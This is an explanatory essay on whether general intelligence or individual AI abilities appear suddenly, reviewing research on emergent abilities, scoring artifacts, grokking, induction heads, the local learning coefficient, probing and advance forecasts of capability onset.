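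A reader of *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* objected that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110 meets it, and that system is just a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If something this simple is Turing-complete, Turing-completeness can't be what separates people from less capable systems. The essay's defence is that general intelligence requires more than a Turing-complete component somewhere in the system. According to a comment on the essay, a mind must be able to build a model of any new environment and turn that model into workable plans.

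This reply prevents Rule 110 from counting as an AGI, but it also weakens the analogy. Turing-completeness is all or nothing because it ignores speed and memory. Rule 110 could in principle run a chess program, but it might take impractically long over each move. Making plans that work in the real world depends on both speed and memory, and systems can be better or worse at it. The analogy therefore shows that a property can have a sharp boundary, but not that general intelligence has one.

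### Jumps that come from the scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that the researcher's choice of scoring rule can produce a jump even if the model improves steadily.

Suppose the answer to a problem is ten tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word, or here a digit) and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

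| Accuracy per token | Share of ten-token answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.02 percentage points to the final score. The same 0.01 increase adds 1.4 points at 0.80 and 6.6 points at 0.95. A model at 0.50 would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, although it gets half of its tokens right. If the next model in the family is ten times larger and reaches 0.95, the chart shows a jump from zero to 60%, even though there is no particular accuracy at which the model starts being able to do the task.

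Quanta Magazine reports that Schaeffer and his colleagues applied this idea to addition. As the number of weights grew, models predicted more of the digit sequence correctly, so the improvement was gradual and predictable instead of a jump. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer says that bigger models perform better, but that nothing yet shows them to be more than the sum of their parts.

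Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They checked the loss on six of their tasks and found that it improved even among small models that scored close to chance. They thought scoring was at best a partial explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a single choice, so errors can't accumulate across tokens.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that combining questions of different difficulty can also distort a curve. Suppose half of a test is easy and half is hard. If a larger model falls from 60% to 40% on the easy half but rises from 10% to 30% on the hard half, the total stays at 35% and doesn't show the progress on hard questions. When a still larger model improves on both halves, the total seems to jump.

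### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

If all the jumps were products of scoring, they would disappear whenever researchers used a continuous score, but some don't. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested checkpoints on two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, one of them in Chinese. They recorded accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score. For one question, the Brier score is

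(1 − probability of the correct option)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong options

A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that gives 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of the others has a score of 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, where lower is better. Any small shift of probability changes this score, so rounding can't produce a jump in it. Yet all three measures began to improve only after the model's loss on ordinary text had fallen below a certain value. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by this loss instead of by model size, so that an ability is emergent if models have it only when their loss is low enough.

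This finding supports only a mild onset for these abilities, because the curves bend from flat to rising rather than leap. The flat part could also hide some progress if a model learns facts before it learns to match them with the lettered options. Loss on ordinary text is itself a behavioural measure, so anyone can check whether a model has passed this bend without examining the model's internals.

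Some tasks have a mathematically guaranteed threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) examines a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No scoring rule can remove that limit. Wei and colleagues suggest that reasoning tasks with many successive steps may also require a network with many layers. But the threshold can move when conditions change. In their survey, training models to write down intermediate steps improved 8-digit addition in models with only 40 million weights, whereas GPT-3 needed 13 billion weights to add 3-digit numbers directly.

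Averaging over several training runs can also conceal jumps. Runs of the same design can differ because each starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If three of ten small models and seven of ten larger ones have learned a skill completely and the rest not at all, the average rises from 30% to 70%, which looks like gradual improvement even though no model has partly learned the skill. Large differences between runs may be uncommon, though. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages in runs with different seeds, although some runs differed substantially.

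Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of scoring explains some reported cases but not all. They cite work by Du and colleagues and three newer studies from 2025 and 2026, including a 2025 study by Schaeffer and colleagues, as evidence of sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during a single training run. In the 2026 study, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped training examples whose losses followed similar paths. The groups corresponded to concepts the model learned abruptly, although the overall loss curve showed nothing unusual at those points. Barez and colleagues still consider it an open question which sudden changes in behaviour come from real changes in the mechanism.

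It seems that some individual abilities do have an onset, but that a jump on a chart isn't enough to identify which ones.

### One skill, many skills and their total

This dispute is about whether one skill can appear suddenly, though people often treat it as if it decided whether AGI will arrive suddenly. An onset of general intelligence would also require many skills to appear together, or their total to cross a boundary that exists without anyone choosing it.

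Imagine 100 skills, each of which a model either has completely or lacks completely. If every increase in size adds one skill, a chart of any single skill shows a cliff, but the total rises in a straight line from 0 to 100. There are then 100 sudden events and no sudden arrival of general intelligence. Barez and colleagues describe a theory along these lines, the quantisation model, which explains why the overall loss falls smoothly during training even though models learn some things abruptly. Zhao writes it in a simplified form:

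loss ≈ sum of the frequencies of all the skills not yet learned

If four skills account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of what a model has to predict, and the model learns the most frequent first, the share it has yet to learn falls from 100% to 60%, 30%, 10% and 0%. With thousands of skills, the steps become too small to see.

The results Wei and colleagues collected don't suggest that skills appear together. In the table above, the amount of training at which an ability appears varies by a factor of about 190. This comparison is rough because it mixes model families, and Wei and colleagues stress that the necessary size also depends on factors such as data quality. Within the GPT-3 family, the abilities to answer exam questions and do longer sums do appear at the same size. But the family has no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights, so abilities that appeared anywhere in that gap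 would seem to appear at the same size.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers better evidence of simultaneous change. It tracked several continuous measures of a model's language during training, including word length and the make-up of its vocabulary, and found that they changed abruptly at the same time. The changes are therefore less likely to be an artifact of scoring. But these measures all reflect the model's command of language, so they would naturally change together. Simultaneous progress in areas such as physics, planning and remembering conversations would be much stronger evidence for an onset of general intelligence.

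Even a simultaneous gain wouldn't establish a natural boundary. If a model rose from 20 to 80 of the 100 skills at once, someone would still have to explain why 80 is enough for general intelligence and 20 isn't. Physicists can usually point to an order parameter, a quantity that is zero on one side of a transition and not on the other. In iron, magnetisation appears by itself when the metal cools below about 770 °C. Nobody has identified an order parameter for general intelligence, and Zhao says that talk of phase transitions in networks remains qualitative unless researchers specify one, along with how the system behaves as its size grows without limit.

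It isn't impossible that one exists. In a model that Zhao discusses, pieces of knowledge are points in a network, and two points are linked if the model can combine them. When links form at random among a very large number of points, a standard result in mathematics gives the share of points in the largest connected group:

| Average links per point | Share in the largest group |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost 0% |
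| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2.0 | 80% |

The model itself determines the boundary, which lies at exactly one link per point. If general intelligence were the ability to connect most of what one knows, it might have a natural onset of this kind. However, the model covers only the knowledge relevant to a particular task, and no one has drawn such a network for everything a language model knows. The boundary would also be easy to miss from outside, because just above it more than four-fifths of the knowledge is still disconnected.

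### Uneven abilities

Current systems make an onset hard to locate because they are far above human level in some respects and below it in others. GPT-5's profile in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues is an example, and Astra's benchmark results are also uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that the contrast will grow in programming. It expects that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time at software projects that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. But it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly less than 30%.

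If the skills that make up general intelligence reach human level years apart, there is no single date on which the whole system does. A rule such as "when the last skill arrives" would give a date, but that date could depend on one missing ability, as hearing would be for a deaf professor. A composite score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise smoothly throughout that period.

Uneven abilities neither refute nor support the theory that general intelligence has an all-or-nothing core. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that language models can look general without being so, because they have ready-made methods for almost any problem we can think to give them. A model in which the core had just formed would look much the same, because it would still use those methods for most tasks. The essay admits that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether it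 has the core, unless the system produces gibberish or takes over the world. Supporters of the theory would need to describe the core precisely enough for someone to look for it, and then show that models with it can do things that otherwise similar models can't.

### Milestones in place of the label

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, prefers to avoid the term AGI. In *Self-sufficient AI* (January 2026), she disagreed with a claim that the model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, partly because AI systems were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. But she didn't find the debate very interesting, because the label is so vague.

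In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a different milestone, which is an AI population that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings, and it would eventually have to invent new technology as materials ran out. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

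This disagreement is more useful than one about what AGI means, because Cotra and Lee have the same event in mind and can argue about robots, factories and the knowledge of experienced workers. But an internal detector still couldn't identify the milestone, because the milestone depends on how widely people have deployed AI systems. The same model could belong to a self-sufficient population in a world full of robots but not in ours, and any number computed from its weights would be the same in both. Instead of a sharp onset, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do some of the work and nobody is sure whether the machines could manage without them.

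### What a detector could mean without an onset

If general intelligence has no sharp onset, a detector could still measure how much of it a system has, and people could agree on a level that counts as AGI. Doctors treat fever this way. Body temperature has no natural boundary between health and illness, but 38 °C is a useful threshold because doctors know roughly what to expect above it. An AGI threshold would need similar support, such as evidence that systems above it can do most office jobs without supervision.

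A metric couldn't date the arrival of general intelligence precisely. Suppose scores rise by 12 points a year and two competent laboratories get scores 6 points apart for the same model. Their dates for crossing any agreed level would differ by half a year, though neither had made a mistake. Raising that level by 12 points would make the date a year later.

Lead time would also lose much of its meaning. If a measure stands at 70 and rises by 12 points a year, anyone can predict that it will reach 82 in about a year, but they could make the same kind of forecast from test scores. The internal measure would be worth the extra effort only if it predicted better than the scores do.

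The weak claim is that a metric could instead detect particular abilities that do have an onset. Such a metric might give a developer a lot of information about what a model is about to learn, but it would not show that general intelligence had arrived.

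## Internal changes that come before behaviour

The best evidence for the weak claim comes from small networks that learn a single task. Researchers can test such a network on every possible question, save many checkpoints, and examine the parts of the finished network to see how it works. In a few cases they have found that the network's internals changed well before its test score did.

### Grokking

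Grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues first reported in 2022, is a long delay between memorising and generalising. A network soon answers all its training questions correctly but does badly on new ones. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the new questions suddenly rises to almost 100%.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with about 230,000 weights that adds numbers modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest. It quickly learned the training questions, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training questions) and then climbed to nearly 100%.

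The delay depends on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours solutions with small weights. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar constraint, and they took much longer when the constraint was weak. With enough training questions, the delay disappeared and the networks improved on both sets at the same time.

### Addition as rotation

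Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so nine is at 270° and five is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. The network does much the same. It represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is the number of times that the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The network then combines the two inputs with a formula from school trigonometry:

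cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

A similar formula gives the sine. The network uses these two values to calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every possible answer *c*. This score is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct.

The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, that wrong answer scores only about 1.4 in total, while the right answer scores 5.

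To check this account, Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making the network's predictions slightly worse.

### What changed while the test score was flat

Nanda and colleagues then applied two measures to the earlier checkpoints. Both start by writing the network's output scores as a sum of waves, much as a chord is a sum of notes.

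To calculate the restricted loss, the researchers kept only the waves that the finished algorithm uses, plus a constant. A low restricted loss means that the general algorithm could already answer the questions if nothing else interfered. To calculate the excluded loss, they deleted only the algorithm's five frequencies and tested the network on the training questions. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so this deletion hardly affects the loss of a network that has only memorised, but it greatly increases the loss of one that relies on the general algorithm.

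| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | begins to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 epochs, the ordinary training and test scores gave no sign of a change, while the other two measures showed the network moving from memorised answers to the general algorithm. The test score didn't improve because the memorised solution interfered with the general algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes this interference as noise. Weight decay eventually removed the memorised solution, since the general algorithm did the same job with smaller weights.

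A quantity like the restricted loss is called a progress measure because it changes gradually while the related behaviour stays flat and then jumps. Signs of the general algorithm appeared in this network long before the behaviour jumped.

The restricted and excluded losses are not fully internal measures, because anyone who had the network's scores for all 12,769 questions could calculate them without seeing its weights. Nanda and colleagues also tracked two quantities that come directly from the weights. The first measures how concentrated the weights are on a few frequencies, and it rose sharply only in the last phase. The second, the sum of the squared weights, fell earlier. But weight decay pushes the weights towards zero whatever the network is learning, so a fall in this sum would be a poor sign of any particular skill.

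### Measures built after the event

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they had already studied the fully trained network and knew that it added by rotation and which five frequencies it used. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such networks use between three and eight frequencies, and that different training settings can lead to a qualitatively different method of addition. A detector built from one network might therefore miss the same skill developing in another.

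Researchers may be able to reduce this dependence on hindsight. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket mechanism", a name that usually refers to parts of a network that start with a random advantage. If researchers could identify the winning frequencies from the starting weights, they could choose the right waves before training. They would still need to know that the task was modular addition and that the network would solve it by rotation.

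The measures also don't show when the jump will come. If restricted loss is falling at epoch 5,000, the jump could come at epoch 6,000 or at epoch 20,000. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict its timing, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

Understanding the mechanism has led to some successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe a theory in which the memorised solution and the general one compete, and weight decay favours whichever gets the same results with smaller weights. Experiments confirmed the theory's prediction of "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too few examples. However, this prediction was about the conditions for a change and didn't come from watching an internal signal in a run whose outcome was unknown.

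### Hidden progress before grokking was explained

Barak, Edelman and colleagues had already proposed a progress measure in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), using a simpler task. In one version, a network receives 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether three particular numbers include an odd or even count of −1s, and the network must learn which three. There are 19,600 possible groups of three, and a network that identified two of the right numbers but ignored the third would still be right only half the time.

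Accuracy stays near 50% for most of the training and then rises quickly. According to a mathematical analysis by Barak and colleagues, each update changes the weights for the three relevant numbers slightly differently from the others, and these small differences add up long before they affect the answers. This explains the pattern better than a random search for the right group of numbers, which would sometimes succeed early. They saw no early successes in a million runs.

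Barak and colleagues made the progress visible by measuring how far the most-changed weight had moved from its starting value. The distance grew during the plateau, and its course differed from that of a network trained on noise. Unlike the restricted loss, this measure doesn't require anyone to know which three numbers matter, and it has been compared with a case in which there was nothing to learn. But a network learning some other task would also move its weights, so the measure isn't specific to parity.

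### Induction heads

Language models provide a less artificial example. A transformer contains attention heads, components that let the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" several times, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs".

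*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 transformers during training. It measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

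Induction heads formed in the same period, and there is strong evidence that they cause much of the improvement in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared. Single-layer models normally can't form these heads and never show the improvement, but they did show it after a design change that made the heads possible in one layer. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, and some of these models had only 15 checkpoints.

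Even if the heads caused the improvement, the two appeared together, so an alarm triggered by the heads would have had no demonstrated lead time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a smaller experiment that measured how much more a head attended to the correct earlier label than to the incorrect one. The timing may still be partly predictable from the training conditions. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal task, the time until the heads emerge grows with the square of the input length.

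Barez and colleagues report two cases in language models where an internal change came before a change in behaviour. Angelica Chen and colleagues found that attention patterns following grammatical relations formed before the model improved on a grammar test, and that suppressing these patterns delayed the improvement. Nicolas Zucchet and colleagues found that the parts of a model that retrieve facts formed while its factual knowledge was on a plateau, shortly before that knowledge grew rapidly. These are the closest examples to the early warning a developer would want. In the grammar study, though, the model's ordinary loss dropped sharply while the patterns were forming, so someone watching only the loss would have known at the same time that something was changing, but not what it was.

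### The local learning coefficient

The measures for modular addition and induction heads were each designed for a known mechanism. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is more general because researchers can estimate it without knowing what a network has learned. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, and it describes the shape of the loss surface around a trained network.

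Suppose someone accepts any weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. The acceptable settings near the trained network fill a certain volume, which shrinks as ε gets smaller. Apart from a possible logarithmic factor, the volume follows the rule

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

and the exponent λ is the LLC.

If a model has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the loss stays below ε when *w* is between −√ε and √ε. This range has a width of 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

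| Tolerance ε | Acceptable width for *w*² | Acceptable width for *w*⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the width shrinks tenfold for *w*² but only about threefold for *w*⁴, whose curve is flatter at the bottom. For an ordinary bowl in *d* dimensions, the LLC is *d*/2. Weights that make no difference to the loss add nothing, so if a straight line's slope is the sum of a million weights, the slope still contributes 1/2 to the LLC. The LLC is therefore a kind of count of the weights that matter, and it is lower for simpler solutions.

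Nobody can measure such volumes directly in a large network. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, use an estimate that Edmund Lau and colleagues developed:

estimated LLC = *n*β × (average loss of nearby weights − loss of the trained weights)

Here *n* is a sample size and β sets how strongly the method favours weights with a low loss. A program finds nearby weights by taking random steps from the trained network's weights, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far away. Without the penalty, the average loss is 1/(2*n*β) for *w*² and 1/(4*n*β) for *w*⁴, so the formula gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4. In a real network, the result can depend on the program's settings and on how the weights are parameterised.

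### Stages in small transformers

Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of small transformers. According to Barez and colleagues, the estimates changed at the same time as identifiable events in the networks' development, such as attention heads taking on specialised roles. One general number could therefore reflect several kinds of reorganisation.

In a 2025 follow-up that Barez and colleagues describe, George Wang and colleagues estimated a separate coefficient for each attention head in a two-layer transformer. Heads with similar functions had similar curves, although the researchers had not specified those functions in advance. The researchers also used the curves to find an undocumented circuit that handles common groups of tokens even when other tokens separate them. The method has an advantage over the restricted loss because it can sometimes reveal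 a mechanism that researchers weren't looking for. However, it needs a lot of computation, and researchers have tried it only on toy models.

Carroll and colleagues used the LLC to investigate why an ability can appear and then vanish. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights to predict the next value in lists of examples, each list generated by a hidden linear rule. A model could memorise the rules in its training data and recognise which one applied, or learn a general method for working out a rule from the examples. Models trained on up to 128 rules ended up memorising them, while those trained on 362 or more ended up with the general method. But with 16 to 128 rules, the models' performance on new rules first improved as they came close to the general method, then got worse as they moved away from it.

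Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing balance between accuracy and simplicity. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution after *n* examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + LLC × ln(*n*)

Suppose the general method's loss is 0.01 higher and its LLC is 10 lower. After 1,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 to its penalty and the lower LLC subtracts 69, so Bayesian learning favours the general method. After 10,000 examples, the loss adds 100 and the LLC subtracts 92, so it favours memorising. Networks don't learn by Bayesian statistics, and Carroll and colleagues say that the exact principle behind training remains unknown. But their estimates supported the explanation, since the LLC of the memorising models rose with the number of rules and overtook that of the general method around where the temporary phase begins.

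These estimates come from fully trained models, so they explain the change after the fact but don't give warning of it. The LLC would also be a poor indicator of general ability, because a high or low value doesn't by itself show which solution a model has found. The memorising solution was the simpler one when there were few rules and the more complex one when there were more.

### The problem with hindsight

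Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective. Researchers train a network, look for transitions, and then match them to changes in the LLC. Nobody has yet used it to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues say much the same about nearly all demonstrations that internal changes precede changes in behaviour.

A researcher who already knows when an ability appeared can more easily find a signal by accident. Suppose they examine 20 unrelated quantities from the preceding period. If each has a 10% chance of bending during that period for no relevant reason, the chance that at least one does is 88%. This objection applies less to the restricted loss, which follows from a tested account of how the network adds, than to an unexplained bend in a general measure.

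Studies that begin with known transitions also rarely report how often a measure changes trend when no new ability follows. Without that number, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. Barak and colleagues' comparison with noise helps, but a developer would also need to know how the measure behaves in networks that are learning other things.

### Reading an answer before the model gives it

*Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) looked more directly, searching for the answer to a question inside a model that still got the question wrong. This single-author preprint studied a transformer with 30 million weights that answered questions about an invented world, where people and things stand in fixed relations. A two-step question might ask for the teacher of Anna's neighbour, and longer questions added steps. There were 40 possible answers. Training moved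 on to longer questions once the model got more than 95% of new questions of the current length right.

Lam-Muir trained one model on questions in opaque symbols and another on questions that resembled English. After two-step questions, the symbolic model needed 70 epochs to master three steps, while the verbal model needed 13,055. The verbal model then mastered four steps in eight epochs, though it had never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step questions correctly during the three-step training. Lam-Muir points out that the scores alone are not enough to conclude that the ability had been developing undetected during that training.

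Lam-Muir used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies the model's activations by adjustable numbers, adds up the results for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest total. Lam-Muir trained the probe on some questions and tested whether it could predict the answers to others, using activations from just before the model would answer. The model had not yet answered any of these questions correctly.

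| | Verbal model | Symbolic model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the trained model | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Probe on an untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Prediction from answer frequencies | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Uniform chance | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The verbal result is weak. The probe did more than twice as well as chance, but it beat a method that used only how common each answer was by just 0.8 percentage points or so. Lam-Muir repeated the analysis 1,000 times with shuffled answers, and only about 1% of the repetitions did as well as the real one. But the shuffled versions averaged 2.9%, below the 4.8% that the frequency-based method scored, so this test doesn't show that the probe's small lead over that method is more than luck.

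The symbolic result is more convincing because the best of 1,000 shuffled versions reached only 6.4%. Even there, 19 of the 40 possible answers were never predicted correctly.

### Why the probe could not follow the ability over time

To look for an early warning, the next step would be to apply the probe at successive checkpoints and see whether its accuracy rises before the model starts to answer correctly. Lam-Muir planned this analysis but found that the design couldn't support it. The test included only questions the model was getting wrong, so questions dropped out as the model learned them. Between one checkpoint and the next, about 9% of the questions dropped out for this reason, and only about 55% still qualified.

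Suppose the probe is right 20% of the time on each of ten easy questions and 2% of the time on each of ten hard ones, so its average is 11%. The model then learns the easy questions, which are removed from the test, and the probe's accuracy on each hard question rises to 4%. The average falls from 11% to 4%, even though the probe has improved on every remaining question. With a different mix of questions, the average could rise even if nothing inside the model had developed.

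Keeping the learned questions in the test wouldn't solve the problem, because the probe might then pick up answers the model was already giving. Lam-Muir instead looked for a fixed group of questions that would qualify throughout a period and include at least two for each of the 40 answers. No group met these conditions for even two consecutive checkpoints. Lam-Muir therefore called the signal's development "not cleanly evaluable" and did not draw a curve. That was the right decision, but it means the study provides no estimate of lead time.

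### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. Lam-Muir cites work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which probes recovered properties that the models didn't need for their task.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes as expected. Nanda and colleagues did this by deleting the five frequencies, and Olsson and colleagues did it by removing induction heads. Lam-Muir reports no such experiment but calls it the necessary next step. A suitable test would be to replace the activations that seem to represent Anna's neighbour with those for another person, and check whether the model then names that person's teacher.

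The distinction matters for a detector because a model's activations could contain information throughout training that the model never uses and that never leads to any ability. An alarm triggered by such information would be false.

### From one known skill to general intelligence

The modular addition task that Nanda and colleagues studied has 12,769 possible questions, each with an exact answer, and one algorithm accounted for nearly everything their network did. A large language model has billions of weights and many overlapping mechanisms, and its developers can't list everything it might be asked. Its training also differs from the grokking experiments in the amount of data, the number of passes through it and the strength of weight decay. Barez and colleagues say that no study has shown that the numerical results carry over to large language models.

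The components that produce an ability may also change. Barez and colleagues describe cases where a model kept an ability but different components came to produce it, and others where components came to serve a different function. A detector that tracks particular components could then signal that an ability had disappeared when other components were producing it.

The restricted loss identifies one skill, but only if researchers already know the mechanism behind it. The LLC can be measured without that knowledge, but a change in it doesn't show which skill is forming, or whether the model is gaining a skill at all. An AGI detector would have to identify general intelligence specifically, even though nobody knows the mechanism behind it.

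To build such a detector the way Nanda and colleagues built theirs, researchers would first need a generally intelligent system. They would have to work out what made it generally intelligent and then search its earlier checkpoints for the first traces. The resulting measure might give a warning about the next such system, but people would have had to recognise the first one by other means.

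## Forecasts of new capabilities that were scored in advance

After a training run has ended, researchers know when an ability appeared and can align their measurements to that moment. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) does this with an internal quantity, *D*, that falls below 1 at about the time a network groks. The crossing is clear when the networks' curves are aligned at the moment of grokking. It disappears when they are aligned at the start of training, because some networks take about ten times as long to grok as others and the average mixes networks at different stages. During a run, researchers can only measure time from the start, and a crossing that coincides with grokking gives no warning anyway. A more useful finding is that, 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, *D* differed between networks that later grokked and networks that didn't.

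*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) describes experiments in which the curvature of the loss surface rose sharply in certain directions 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. To turn this into a forecast, someone would have to fix a rule in advance, such as "when the curvature passes this value, the network will grok 600 to 1,600 steps later", and test it on runs that were not used to choose the value. The rule could then fail, because a network might grok after 3,000 steps, before the curvature passed the value, or never. Even a successful rule would be of little use if a simpler method, such as watching the loss, did as well.

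*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) comes closer to this standard. It tests an alarm for grokking on 17 fresh runs, of which five grokked, and reports lead time and false alarms together. Lower thresholds gave earlier alarms but more false ones. Only 12 runs didn't grok, so one false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by about eight percentage points.

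### What the training settings already predict

Induction heads, the components that continue a pattern from earlier in a text, are a good subject for forecasts because they form early and abruptly in almost every language model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, forecast when they form without looking inside the model. Their formula needs only the batch size *B*, which is the number of passages the model processes before each change to its weights, and the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each passage:

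number of updates ≈ e^13.263 / (*B*^0.369 × *C*^0.616)

Doubling the batch size reduces the predicted number of updates by about 23%, and doubling the context size reduces it by about 35%. The 35 models used for the fit had between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and the number of weights made no significant difference.

For six combinations of settings, Aoyama and colleagues trained three models each from different random starting weights. The formula gives the following predictions for them:

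| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16,000 | 20,300 | −21% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,800 | 6,730 | +1% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,890 | 3,210 | −10% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,890 | 2,870 | −34% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,340 | 970 | +38% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 805 | 813 | −1% |

These errors are larger than the paper's headline correlation of 0.986 suggests. That correlation compares predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. The number of tokens is updates × *B* × *C*, so both numbers include *B* × *C*, which the formula doesn't have to predict. A stricter test fitted the formula to 28 of the models and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. Over five such rounds, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. This is still very good for a formula with two inputs that are known before training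 starts.

The training data also largely determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed a repeat at least 30% of the time, but not if it did so 10% or 20% of the time.

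An internal measure has to improve on these predictions. Suppose a researcher trains networks with ten different batch sizes and finds that some internal quantity changes earlier in networks that acquire induction heads earlier. The quantity may only be responding to batch size. If so, the researcher could have made the same forecast much earlier from the batch size alone.

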